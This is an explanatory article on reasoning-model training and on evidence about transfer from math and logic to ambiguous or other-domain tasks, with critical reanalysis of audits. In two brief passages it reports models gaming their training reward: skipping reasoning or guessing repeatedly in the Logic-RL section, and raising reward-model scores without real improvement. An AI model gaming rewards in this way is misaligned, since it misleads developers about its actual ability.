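# How well reasoning models trained on mathematics and logic handle ambiguous problems and other domains

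## How reasoning models are trained and what makes a problem ambiguous

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, were the first successful examples, and other companies soon followed. Developers train these models heavily on mathematics, computer code and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers. People then use them for contracts, diagnoses, business plans and incomplete requests, where a program often can't check the answer and there is sometimes no single right one. Researchers disagree about how well the training carries over, partly because they use the same terms to mean different things.

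### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts from a base model, which in the simplest case is a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Such a model has absorbed a lot of information but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, because it is extending a pattern.

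The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with written solutions and adjust the model to make each token of those solutions more likely. For reasoning, the solutions often come from a stronger model, a practice called distillation. SFT trains the model to imitate the solutions whether or not they are good.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. For example, *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small model on puzzles about an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight", and Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave".

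Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then her remark is true and Oliver is a knave. But both halves of his "if and only if" are then false, so his whole statement is true, which is impossible for a knave. The only assignment that works is therefore that Zoey is a knave, whose remark is false, and Oliver is a knight, whose statement is true.

In training, the model receives the puzzle with an instruction to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its conclusion inside another. The model samples its response partly by chance, so its responses to the same puzzle vary. A program then reads the conclusion. Xie and colleagues gave 1 point for the right layout and −1 for a wrong one. For the answer, they gave 2 points if it fully matched the solution, −1.5 if it did not, and −2 if the program could not find one. Their early rules were too loose, and the model learned shortcuts such as skipping the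 reasoning or guessing repeatedly, so they kept tightening the rules. A program can also check such an answer against the puzzle itself. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) treats each identity as a true-or-false variable and each statement as a constraint that a solver can test.

A response that names no identities scores −2, half a point less than one that names them wrongly. This is sensible for these puzzles because each has exactly one solution, so "it cannot be determined" is always a mistake. But it also means that this training never rewards a model for noticing that a question has no answer.

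Researchers deliberately filter out ambiguous questions. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses knights-and-knaves puzzles and sums in which letters stand for digits. The researchers generated 27,834 of these sums, tried all 720 ways of assigning digits to the three letters, and discarded the 5,162 sums without a unique solution. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws its science questions from a collection that also covers law, economics and the humanities and includes open-ended questions. It keeps only multiple-choice questions from science and engineering subjects with a single correct answer. This filtering is reasonable because a reward that depends on an answer key needs a reliable key, but it leaves a model with little practice on ambiguous problems.

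### How rewards change the model

A raw reward is hard to use by itself, because 1 point on an easy question means less than 1 point on a hard one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later studies, deals with this by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them with each other. Each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

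Say the model writes eight answers to the Zoey puzzle, the number that Yang and colleagues used per problem, and two are right. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy. (Xie and colleagues used a related algorithm, REINFORCE++.)

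If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because there are no right and wrong answers to compare. For this reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time.

All of this requires a way to check answers. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the verifiable reward as 1 when the final answer is equivalent to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 earns the reward if it answers 77. If the model is asked to explain opportunity cost, Lambert's contrasting example, no reference answer can separate a clear explanation from a muddled one.

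For requests like that, developers use a reward model, which is a second model that scores whole responses. They show people (or another language model) pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and fit the scores so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A has a 50 percent chance of winning when the scores are equal and about a 73 percent chance when its score is one point higher. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses to new prompts without a reference answer, and GRPO can use those scores just as it uses a verifier's. But the scores only estimate what people like, so a model under training can learn to raise its score without getting better. DeepSeek-AI (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeek-R1* and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

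A verifiable problem can have more than one solution. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests. RLVR requires an agreed way to check solutions, which most puzzles and programming exercises have but most business plans lack.

DeepSeek used these methods differently in two models. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model using RLVR on mathematics, code and logic, without any SFT. The model became very good at those subjects, but its developers found it limited at writing and open-domain questions. For DeepSeek-R1, they added an initial set of worked examples, a further round of SFT that included non-reasoning data, and a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed rule-based rewards with reward models. Training recipes have since become more elaborate. Lambert describes 2026 models whose developers train separate specialists and then merge them into one model,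 with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

If a released reasoning model does badly on a legal case, its mathematics training is only one of several possible causes.

### Structure, domain and difficulty

In educational psychology, *Toward a design theory of problem solving* (Jonassen, 2000) distinguished problems by how structured, domain-specific and complex they are. It also proposed eleven types of problem, which EduTechWiki's *Problem solving* lists: logical, algorithmic, story, rule-using, decision-making, troubleshooting, diagnosis-solution, strategic performance, case analysis, design and dilemma.

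A well-structured problem has a clear goal, all the information it needs and a known way to check the answer. Solving an algebraic equation for x is a standard example, and SERC's guide for teachers, *Well structured versus Ill structured problems* (2010), adds converting units of measure. The Zoey puzzle is also well structured. Dilemmas are at the other end of the range. Suppose a town can afford to keep either its library or its only bus route. People can disagree about what the goal is, which facts matter and what would count as success, and two careful answers can contradict each other without either being a mistake. Most of the types in between have some features of both. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) uses these types to sort the reasoning that models write.

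Being far from mathematics and being ill-structured are separate dimensions of a problem. A multiple-choice question from a medical licensing exam is out-of-domain for a model trained only on mathematics, yet it has four or five options and an answer key. A word problem that gives a train's speed and asks for its arrival time is mathematical, but it cannot be solved if the distance is missing.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do not distinguish ambiguity from a change of domain. They call mathematics and code "structured" and legal, medical and financial tasks "unstructured". Unstructured tasks, in their view, require judgement and tolerance of ambiguity. That describes legal work fairly, but it fits their benchmarks less well, because they grade all of them by accuracy, which requires a right answer. A poor result on such a test is therefore good evidence that a model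 struggles with a change of domain, but much weaker evidence that it struggles with ambiguity.

Difficulty is also separate from ambiguity. An eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzle allows 256 combinations of identities, of which exactly one fits. In tests by Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's older general model GPT-4o solved 68 percent of two-person puzzles and 11 percent of eight-person ones. The larger puzzles were just as clear but took more work to solve.

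### Ambiguous, underspecified, unanswerable

Difficult questions yield to better or longer reasoning. Some other questions do not, and they call for different responses.

An ambiguous question has two or more readings with different answers. For example, "What is the population of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the American state. Both figures are easy to find, but the question doesn't specify which one the person wants. A good response either asks which place the person means or gives both figures.

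An underspecified question leaves out information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline to answer when they should, gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The question has only one sensible reading and the arithmetic is easy (50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog, 150 for a 30-kilogram one), but a model can't work out the weight by reasoning. It has to ask for the weight or explain how to do the multiplication, because a confident number would be dangerous.

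Ambiguity and missing information sometimes overlap. The Georgia question arguably lacks information too, namely what the person meant, and Kirichenko and colleagues classify unclear intentions as underspecification. The distinction is still useful because a model can often list the readings of an ambiguous question and answer each one, but it can't do this for the dog's weight, which could be almost anything.

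Other questions are unanswerable, at least for now, no matter what the person adds. For example, nobody knows what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, and the right response is to say so. Researchers often use "unanswerable" more loosely to include underspecified questions and questions with false premises.

Declining to give a definite answer, which researchers call abstention, is a good response to the questions about the dog's dose and Caesar's dinner. It is usually a poor response to the dilemma about the library and the bus route, because a council that asks for advice wants a recommendation with reasons, and just calling the matter subjective doesn't help. So a model could be good at spotting missing facts and bad at dilemmas, or the reverse.

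### Three claims that look alike

Critics often say that reasoning models "don't generalize". That can mean at least three things: that the models score lower on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, that the gains from training on mathematics or logic don't transfer to other tasks, or that the training causes forgetting, leaving the models worse at other tasks than before. The invented scores below, in percent before and after training on mathematics, show how a model can have some of these problems without the others.

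| Invented model | Mathematics | Case analyses | What holds for case analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 70 | 30 → 45 | Lower score, but the gain transferred |
| B | 40 → 70 | 75 → 75 | No transfer, but no lower score and no forgetting |
| C | 40 → 70 | 85 → 78 | Forgetting, but still no lower score |

A critic who saw only the final scores might blame the mathematics training for model A's weakness at case analyses, though the training helped model A and harmed model C, which looks fine. A model that forgets on a task cannot also gain on that task, so the second and third claims are not fully independent for any single task. Across several tasks, a model can forget on one and gain on another. Model C, for example, might lose 7 points on case analyses and gain 10 on legal questions.

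The claims also need different evidence. One test of the finished model is enough to show a lower score, though 45 percent on one benchmark and 70 on another may only mean that the first has harder questions or stricter graders. Showing transfer or forgetting also requires the score from before training, and preferably an experiment in which nothing else changed. DeepSeek-AI's remark about R1-Zero's limited writing, for instance, supports only the first claim, because it doesn't compare R1-Zero's writing with the base model's.

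Reasoning models are also criticized as brittle, though most people use the word vaguely. Here it means that performance falls sharply after a change to the task that a competent person would handle. Deleting Oliver's statement from the Zoey puzzle is such a change, but increasing the number of islanders from two to eight is not, because most people would struggle with that too. Without Oliver's statement, the puzzle has two solutions: either Zoey is a knight and Oliver is a knave, or the reverse. Someone who could solve the original would quickly notice this and say so. A model is brittle in this sense if it solves the original nearly every time but gives one definite pair of identities for the shortened version. Attributing that brittleness to RLVR would also require testing the base model on the shortened puzzle.

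## How transfer is measured, and what audits of released models found

One way to look for transfer is to give released reasoning models and their base models the same tests, then compare the changes in scores across subjects. In two such audits, Hu and colleagues tested 18 models, and Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Both groups concluded that many models improve at mathematics or code without improving at much else. Parts of their data support this, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers converted test scores into a measure of transfer and how well they measured the base models.

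### Gains in points and in odds

Hu and colleagues used 16 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Four covered mathematics, seven covered programming, and five covered what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning: medicine (two benchmarks), law, finance, and checking claims against tables. For each group of benchmarks they calculated an average gain in accuracy, weighted by the number of answers graded:

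weighted gain = sum of (answers graded × change in accuracy) ÷ total answers graded

Suppose a model loses 5 points on a benchmark with 1,000 questions and gains 40 points on one with 100. Its average gain is −0.9 points if the benchmarks are weighted by number of questions, and +17.5 points if they are weighted equally. Weighting by number of questions makes sense if every question matters equally, but it makes less sense if each benchmark stands for a different skill, because the largest benchmark can determine the result.

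Their second measure is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A model that goes from 50 to 60 percent moves from odds of 1 to odds of 1.5, for a ratio of 1.5. A model that goes from 90 to 95 percent moves from 9 to 19, for a ratio of about 2.1, since it has halved its errors. To combine several benchmarks, the researchers calculated a common odds ratio:

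common odds ratio = sum of (answers × accuracy after × error rate before) ÷ sum of (answers × accuracy before × error rate after)

An odds ratio above 1 means improvement. They then used a standard statistical test (Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel) to check whether each ratio differed from 1 by more than chance would explain. With so many graded answers, even small changes are statistically significant. DeepScaleR, a small model trained on mathematics, had a significant out-of-domain gain of 1.67 points, with an odds ratio of 1.07. The test only accounts for chance variation in the answers, so a faulty scoring rule could also produce a significant result.

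### The audit by Hu and colleagues

The researchers started with 466 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each had at least ten likes and mentioned reasoning in its description. Thirty-one had been trained with reinforcement learning. Of those, twelve were modest in size, had public training data and were built on a base model that could already follow instructions. The researchers then added some larger versions and one more small model, for a total of 18 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

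On average, the models gained 2.87 points in-domain and lost 3.19 points out-of-domain, a gap of about 6.1 points. But a few extreme models account for much of that gap. Five of the 18 did better out-of-domain than in-domain, and the median gap is about 2.5 points. The published gap of −2.13 for one of the five, the chat model Thespis, is a misprint for −21.28. The table below gives averages recomputed from the published figures.

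| Models | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18, mean | +2.9 | −3.2 | 6.1 |
| All 18, median | +1.7 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Without the two largest in-domain gains, mean | −0.2 | −3.7 | 3.4 |
| Five models with the same base model, mean | +3.3 | −0.3 | 3.6 |

The third row leaves out two versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner, which trained on coding problems they generated themselves and gained 30 and 25 points in-domain. Without them, the average in-domain gain disappears. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own training domain. Those eight provide little evidence about transfer, because they had no gain to transfer. Of the ten that improved in-domain, four also improved out-of-domain and six got worse, one by only 0.04 points.

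The out-of-domain result also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Hu and colleagues cite the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, with a result of −23.31 points (−38.80 elsewhere in their paper), as a striking case of failed transfer. Yet the model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain benchmarks, and the unweighted average of the nine changes is about +14 points. Its score on LegalBench, a collection of legal questions, fell from 61.7 to 17.5 percent. No other out-of-domain score fell by more than 8 points, so LegalBench must carry at least two-fifths of the weight to produce a result of −23. The weighting can also hide a large drop. OREAL-32B, a mathematics model, fell from 65.2 to 10.4 percent on HumanEval, a small set of programming exercises, but its out-of-domain result is still −0.04.

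The sign of the average out-of-domain change depends on the measure. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues replace changes in points with changes relative to the starting score, which moves the out-of-domain average from −3.19 points to +90.6 percent. The average out-of-domain odds ratio is also above 1, at 1.32. A handful of models with starting scores near zero account for this, since going from 1 to 5 percent is a relative gain of 400 percent. Hu and colleagues see the relative figures as strengthening their conclusion, because the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain results widens to 257 percentage points. The gap does widen, but it's hard to describe an average gain of 90 percent as a failure to transfer.

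The five models in the last row of the table offer the fairest comparison in the audit because they all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and so have the same starting scores. All trained on mathematics, code or both. They gained about 3 points in-domain and stayed roughly level elsewhere. One of them, ZR1, had a significant out-of-domain loss of 5.47 points, but it improved on four of the five benchmarks, and the loss came entirely from the finance benchmark, where its score fell from 52.0 to 26.6 percent.

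Hu and colleagues also broke the results down by subject. Models trained on mathematics or code gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. Those trained only on code improved more on mathematics (15.44 points) than on code (9.49). This breakdown is the best support for their view that gains spread between mathematics and code but not to law, medicine or finance. The 0.27-point loss is close to zero, so it is evidence of a lack of transfer rather than of forgetting.

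### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues sorted 12 benchmarks into three groups. The mathematics group has MATH500 (500 competition-style problems), OlympiadBench, and two years of the AIME, an American competition exam with 30 problems a year. The "other reasoning" group covers graduate-level science, programming, planning and healthcare exams. The "non-reasoning" group covers answering questions in a conversation about a passage (CoQA), using common sense about time (MC-TACO), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and telling facts from fabrications (HaluEval).

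For each benchmark, they divided the change in score by the base model's score. They averaged these relative gains within each group and then calculated

Transferability Index = (average relative gain on the other group ÷ average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

An index of 50 means that the other group's scores grew half as much as the mathematics scores, in relative terms. If the model improved at mathematics, a negative index means that the other group's scores fell.

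One example is a model that Huan and colleagues trained themselves, using reinforcement learning on mathematics. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Benchmark | Base model | After training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | +309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | +45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | +21% |
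| *Average, mathematics* | | | *+176%* |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | +1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | +14% |
| *Average, non-reasoning* | | | *+52%* |

Dividing 51.6 by 175.9 and multiplying by 100 gives the published index of 29.3. Most of it comes from CoQA. Without that benchmark, the average non-reasoning gain is about 8 percent and the index drops to 4.6. It is more accurate to say that the model improved a little on three of the four tests and a lot on CoQA than to report only the index.

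Low starting scores have the same effect in mathematics. The base model's 9.3 percent on AIME 2025 is fewer than three of the 30 problems. If it had solved one more, the relative gain on that exam would have been about 200 percent instead of 309.

Small gains in mathematics can distort the index even more. Huan and colleagues also trained two SFT models from the same base to imitate a larger model's solutions, one set written with the larger model's long "thinking" mode on and the other with it off. The model trained on the solutions without long thinking has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning. Its score on the planning benchmark ACPBench rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548 percent, which raised its average gain on other reasoning to 134 percent. Its average relative gain on mathematics was only 18 percent, and 134 divided by 18 is more than 7. Without ACPBench, the index would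 be about −25, because the model's scores on programming and healthcare fell by more, in relative terms, than its science score rose.

The other SFT model gained almost exactly as much on other reasoning, 135 percent on average, but it gained 157 percent on mathematics, which gives an index of about 86. The published value is 68.6, which is also the model's ACPBench score, so it looks like a copying mistake. The two models have nearly the same relative gain outside mathematics, but their indices are 742 and 86 because the first model gained much less on mathematics. The index compares a model's gains outside mathematics with its gains on mathematics, so it does not show which model is better at planning or programming.

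### The audit by Huan and colleagues

Huan and colleagues found that released models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) transferred better than those trained with SFT. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. The contrast is weaker for other reasoning tasks, where all six RL models and eight of the nine SFT models have a positive index. SFT on reasoning problems therefore usually helped with science, programming or planning.

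Because the index is so sensitive to low scores, it's worth comparing it with the plain average change on the four non-reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Index, non-reasoning | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL | RL | 104.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-SimpleRL | RL | 76.6 | +13.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL | RL | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B | RL | 38.9 | +0.3 |
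| SimpleRL-7B | RL | 11.4 | +2.8 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | −6.8 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | −3.1 | −0.5 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | −6.7 | −3.3 |
| Seven other SFT models | SFT | −24.5 to −166.3 | −17.0 to −41.6 |

The model with the highest index did not improve on average. Its score rose by one percentage point on CoQA (from 0.3 to 1.3 percent) and on HaluEval (from 1.1 to 2.1 percent), which are large relative gains only because the starting scores were so low. It got slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. Its base model scored zero on both AIME exams, so the relative gain there is undefined, and the published index of 104.5 can be reproduced only by leaving those exams out. For General-Reasoner, the published index doesn't match the published scores, which give about −6.

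LIMO and DAPO have nearly identical indices, even though DAPO lost more than four times as many points. The index divides losses by the relative gain in mathematics, and DAPO's gain was much larger, so its larger losses produced a similar index.

Measured in raw points, most of the SFT models' scores fell sharply on these tests, while most of the RL models' scores changed little. Only one RL model made a large gain. These results support the claim that SFT on reasoning solutions often comes with forgetting, but give much less support to the idea that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models better at conversation or following instructions.

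### What audits cannot show

An audit compares models that differ in many ways at once, and one of the most important differences is the model each one started from. All six RL models in Huan and colleagues' comparison began as purely pretrained models, but seven of the nine SFT models began as versions that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so those seven had more existing ability to lose. For example, SimpleRL-7B and OpenThinker2-7B finished with almost the same score on IFEval, 48.4 and 47.7 percent. SimpleRL-7B's score counts as a gain of 1 point because its pretrained base model scored 47.4, while OpenThinker2-7B's counts as a loss of 32 points because its instruction-tuned base model scored 80.0.

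One pair of models, the two General-Reasoner models, avoids this problem because they share a base model and a source of training questions. The SFT version lost 22 points on average on the non-reasoning benchmarks, and the RL version gained 0.3. So the difference between the methods is probably real, although the audit can't show how large it is or what causes it. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* accepted for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference attributes the better transfer to on-policy training (training on text the model itself generates), whether by reinforcement learning or supervised learning.

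The audit by Hu and colleagues has a different problem with starting points. Seven of its 18 "base" models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so they had already learned to write long reasoning traces before the training under study. For these seven, the audit measures what a further round of reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model, but not what the first round did.

Differences in training data also make the results harder to interpret. Four of the 18 models were trained on both mathematics and code, so it is unclear which subject produced a given change. Four others were trained on finance, chat or following instructions. Without those four, the averages are +5.6 points in-domain and −2.3 out-of-domain, somewhat more favorable to training on mathematics and code than the headline figures. The models also differ in algorithm, amount of training and length of answers.

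The audits cover fairly small open models because researchers need access to both the trained model and its base model, and companies rarely publish both for their largest systems. Results for larger models could be better or worse. Within Hu and colleagues' sample, the out-of-domain change shows no clear pattern with size. For the three Absolute Zero models, it was +2.6 points at 3 billion parameters, −23.3 at 7 billion and +24.3 at 14 billion.

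Like Hu and colleagues' benchmarks, all of Huan and colleagues' have answer keys or checkable instructions, so neither audit says much about ambiguity.

Both groups also ran controlled experiments, in which they trained models themselves and varied one thing at a time. This removes most of the differences between training recipes, but experiments, like audits, still depend on measuring the base model correctly.

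### Starting scores and answer formats

Programs that grade mathematics answers usually look for them in a particular place, such as inside a box at the end of the response. A pretrained model may solve the problem but be marked wrong because it puts the answer somewhere else or keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. In reinforcement learning, a model learns early where to put its answer, because otherwise it gets no reward. Its score then rises on every benchmark that uses a similar format, which looks just like transfer.

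Qwen3-4B-Base shows how large the effect can be. In Yang and colleagues' training logs, this model scores between 36 and 42 percent on MATH500 at the first step. Yin and colleagues measured the same model on the same benchmark at 71.6 percent. The difference of about 30 points is larger than any of the gains on MATH500 in those logs, which range from 18 to 26 points depending on the training subject. (For comparison, Huan and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B-Base, a model more than three times as large, at 60.4 percent.)

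Yang and colleagues' training still seems to have improved scores. Their model trained only on mathematics scores 66.3 percent at the end of the logs but 82.8 percent in their final results, so the logs seem to understate scores after training as well as before it. If the higher scores from before and after training are comparable, the gain is about 11 points instead of 26. This is only a rough estimate, because the two scores come from different test set-ups.

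Some starting scores in Hu and colleagues' audit are also implausible. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, the 3-billion-parameter version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder scores 67.3 percent, while the 7-billion version scores 0.5 percent and the 14-billion version 5.0 percent. The larger versions are very unlikely to fail at simple programs that the smallest can write, so most likely the test could not read their answers. The Absolute Zero models with the huge in-domain gains were built on these two larger versions. In another case, a base model solves 40.5 percent of the problems on the AMC, a school competition, and 81.2 percent of a set of easy word problems, but only 8.0 percent of MATH500.

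A model can also seem to have forgotten a skill because of how its answers are formatted. Skywork-o1-Open, trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2 to 7.1 percent on TabFact, a yes-or-no task of deciding whether a table supports a statement. Guessing would give about 50 percent. The score is probably so low because the scoring program could not recognize an answer in most responses, not because the model became bad at reading tables. This model has the second-worst out-of-domain result in the audit.

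Huan and colleagues' data contain similar evidence. They tested Alibaba's own finished version of Qwen3-14B once with its thinking mode on and once with it off.

| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 |
| MC-TACO | 74.9 | 66.1 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 |

Both columns come from the same network, so the model can't have lost the knowledge or skill that these tests need. Either the long reasoning makes its answers worse, or it puts them in a form that the scoring program rejects. Either would be a problem for someone who wants a short reply. The SFT models in the audit also write long reasoning traces, and their low scores on the same benchmarks may partly have the same cause. In that case, a different prompt could recover some of the ability they seem to have lost.

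Small decisions by the testers can matter just as much. In tests by Yin and colleagues, some programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote contained the characters "\n" instead of line breaks, so they would not run. Converting these characters into line breaks raised the model's MBPP score from 9.8 to 43.1 percent, but raised the scores of the models trained with RLVR by less than 1 point. The model trained on mathematics gained about 23 points over the base model on MBPP with the correction, and would have gained about 55 without it.

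The same training run can also look like severe forgetting or strong transfer, depending on when the model is tested. One of Yin and colleagues' smaller models scored 58.5 percent on HumanEval before training, 7.3 percent after a single pass through the mathematics problems, and 82.9 percent by the end of training. They attribute the scores after the first pass mostly to how quickly each model learned the response format.

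Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most of them reported starting scores well below the official or standardized figures. In several cases, the trained model did worse than its base model does when tested properly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on mathematics benchmarks shift with the sampling settings, random seed, prompt wording and even hardware. On an exam with 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a gain of a few points from a single run is very weak evidence of improvement.

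Better testing shrinks the gains but doesn't eliminate them. Yin and colleagues sorted Qwen3-4B-Base's wrong answers on MATH500 and found that 1.8 percent of all its responses had sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer, while 26.6 percent had faulty reasoning. After RLVR on mathematics, the share with faulty reasoning fell to 19.6 percent. Most of the model's 8-point gain therefore came from fewer reasoning errors, an improvement that could in principle transfer to other domains.

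## Experiments that train on one structured domain

Experiments that train one model on a single subject avoid many of the problems with audits, but their results still conflict. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all eight non-mathematical scores in one experiment, slightly lowered the out-of-domain average in another, and had mixed effects in a third. The results differ partly because the researchers started with different models and partly because they tested them differently.

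### Training on logic puzzles

Yang and colleagues came closest to testing pure logic training. They used GRPO to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, each on 5,000 problems from one subject: mathematics, science, knights-and-knaves puzzles, or a collection of 36 other kinds of puzzle. The science test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The table shows scores in percent at the first and last training steps.

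| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Knights and knaves | Mixed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Mixed puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

The logic model scored 97.7 percent on knights and knaves puzzles, the type it was trained on, and 88.1 percent in a separate final evaluation. Either score is a huge gain. It also gained 24 points on MATH500, almost as many as the model trained on mathematics, but only 3 on the mixed puzzles. This would be surprising if the training had taught it to reason logically in general, because its scores on other logic puzzles should then have risen at least as much as its score on competition mathematics. However, the mixed puzzles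 are hard for this model, and even training directly on them only brought it to 29 percent.

A more likely explanation is that almost any training brings out mathematical ability the model already has, since training on each of the four subjects raised MATH500 scores substantially. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model saw a lot of mathematics in pretraining and much less logic. Answer format probably matters too, because even the model trained on logic scored lower in these logs than the untrained model did in Yin and colleagues' tests.

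The GPQA results are even harder to interpret. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The untrained model scored between 8 and 11 percent, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer the grader could read. After logic training it still scored below the guessing rate, so its 13-point gain isn't evidence that it got better at science.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, ran a similar experiment, training a larger pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, on 5,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles. The model's score on these puzzles rose from 17.9 to 94.3 percent, and its MATH500 score rose from 56.4 to 68.4. But its programming scores fell, from 70.1 to 60.4 percent on HumanEval and from 64.8 to 51.8 on MBPP.

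After training on a different kind of logic puzzle, the same model also went from 0.3 to 30.7 percent on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to fill in a grid. Training on computer code raised the Zebra score to 31.2 percent, training on mathematics raised it to about 21, and training on very similar grid puzzles raised it to 34.6. Most of the improvement therefore did not require training on logic puzzles, and the untrained model's 0.3 percent probably reflects how it wrote its answers more than how it reasoned.

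Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results for transfer in *REASONING GYM*, which introduces a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions, on one category of problem at a time. Training on logic raised its score on the "cognition" category from 11.6 to 24.9 percent and on graph problems from 19.8 to 28.9 percent. Its score rose 3 points on algorithmic problems and fell about 1 point on games. Algorithmic training had the largest effects, raising the algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 percent and the geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 percent. Thirteen of the 16 cross-category results they report are gains.

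These gains may also come partly from formatting, because the training gave a small reward for a correctly formatted answer and all the tests came from the same library. The researchers also used two outside benchmarks, but only to test models trained on the library's mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH500 is drawn, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained half a point, less than the margin of error. The published results don't include a test of the logic-trained model on mathematics, which would be the most useful test here.

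### Training a distilled model on mathematics

After their audit, Hu and colleagues experimented on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small distilled model that was the starting point for five of the audited models. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on "knowledge-intensive" subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics model gained 3.13 points in-domain and lost 1.81 points out-of-domain, and both changes were statistically significant.

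The out-of-domain loss was limited to a few benchmarks. The model improved on eight of the twelve, and the unweighted average change was about +0.5 points. By far the largest drop was on FinBench, the finance benchmark, where the score fell from 52.0 to 44.7 percent. No other score fell by more than 3 points. The FinBench score also fell by 4.8 points after training on code and by 10.6 after training on knowledge-intensive questions, so the drop isn't specific to training on mathematics.

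In a longer run, Hu and colleagues tested the mathematics model every 100 steps. The table shows some of these results. One full pass through the training problems takes 600 steps.

| Training steps | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 | 2.06 |
| 300 | +3.19 | −0.63 | 3.82 |
| 600 | +4.53 | −0.92 | 5.45 |
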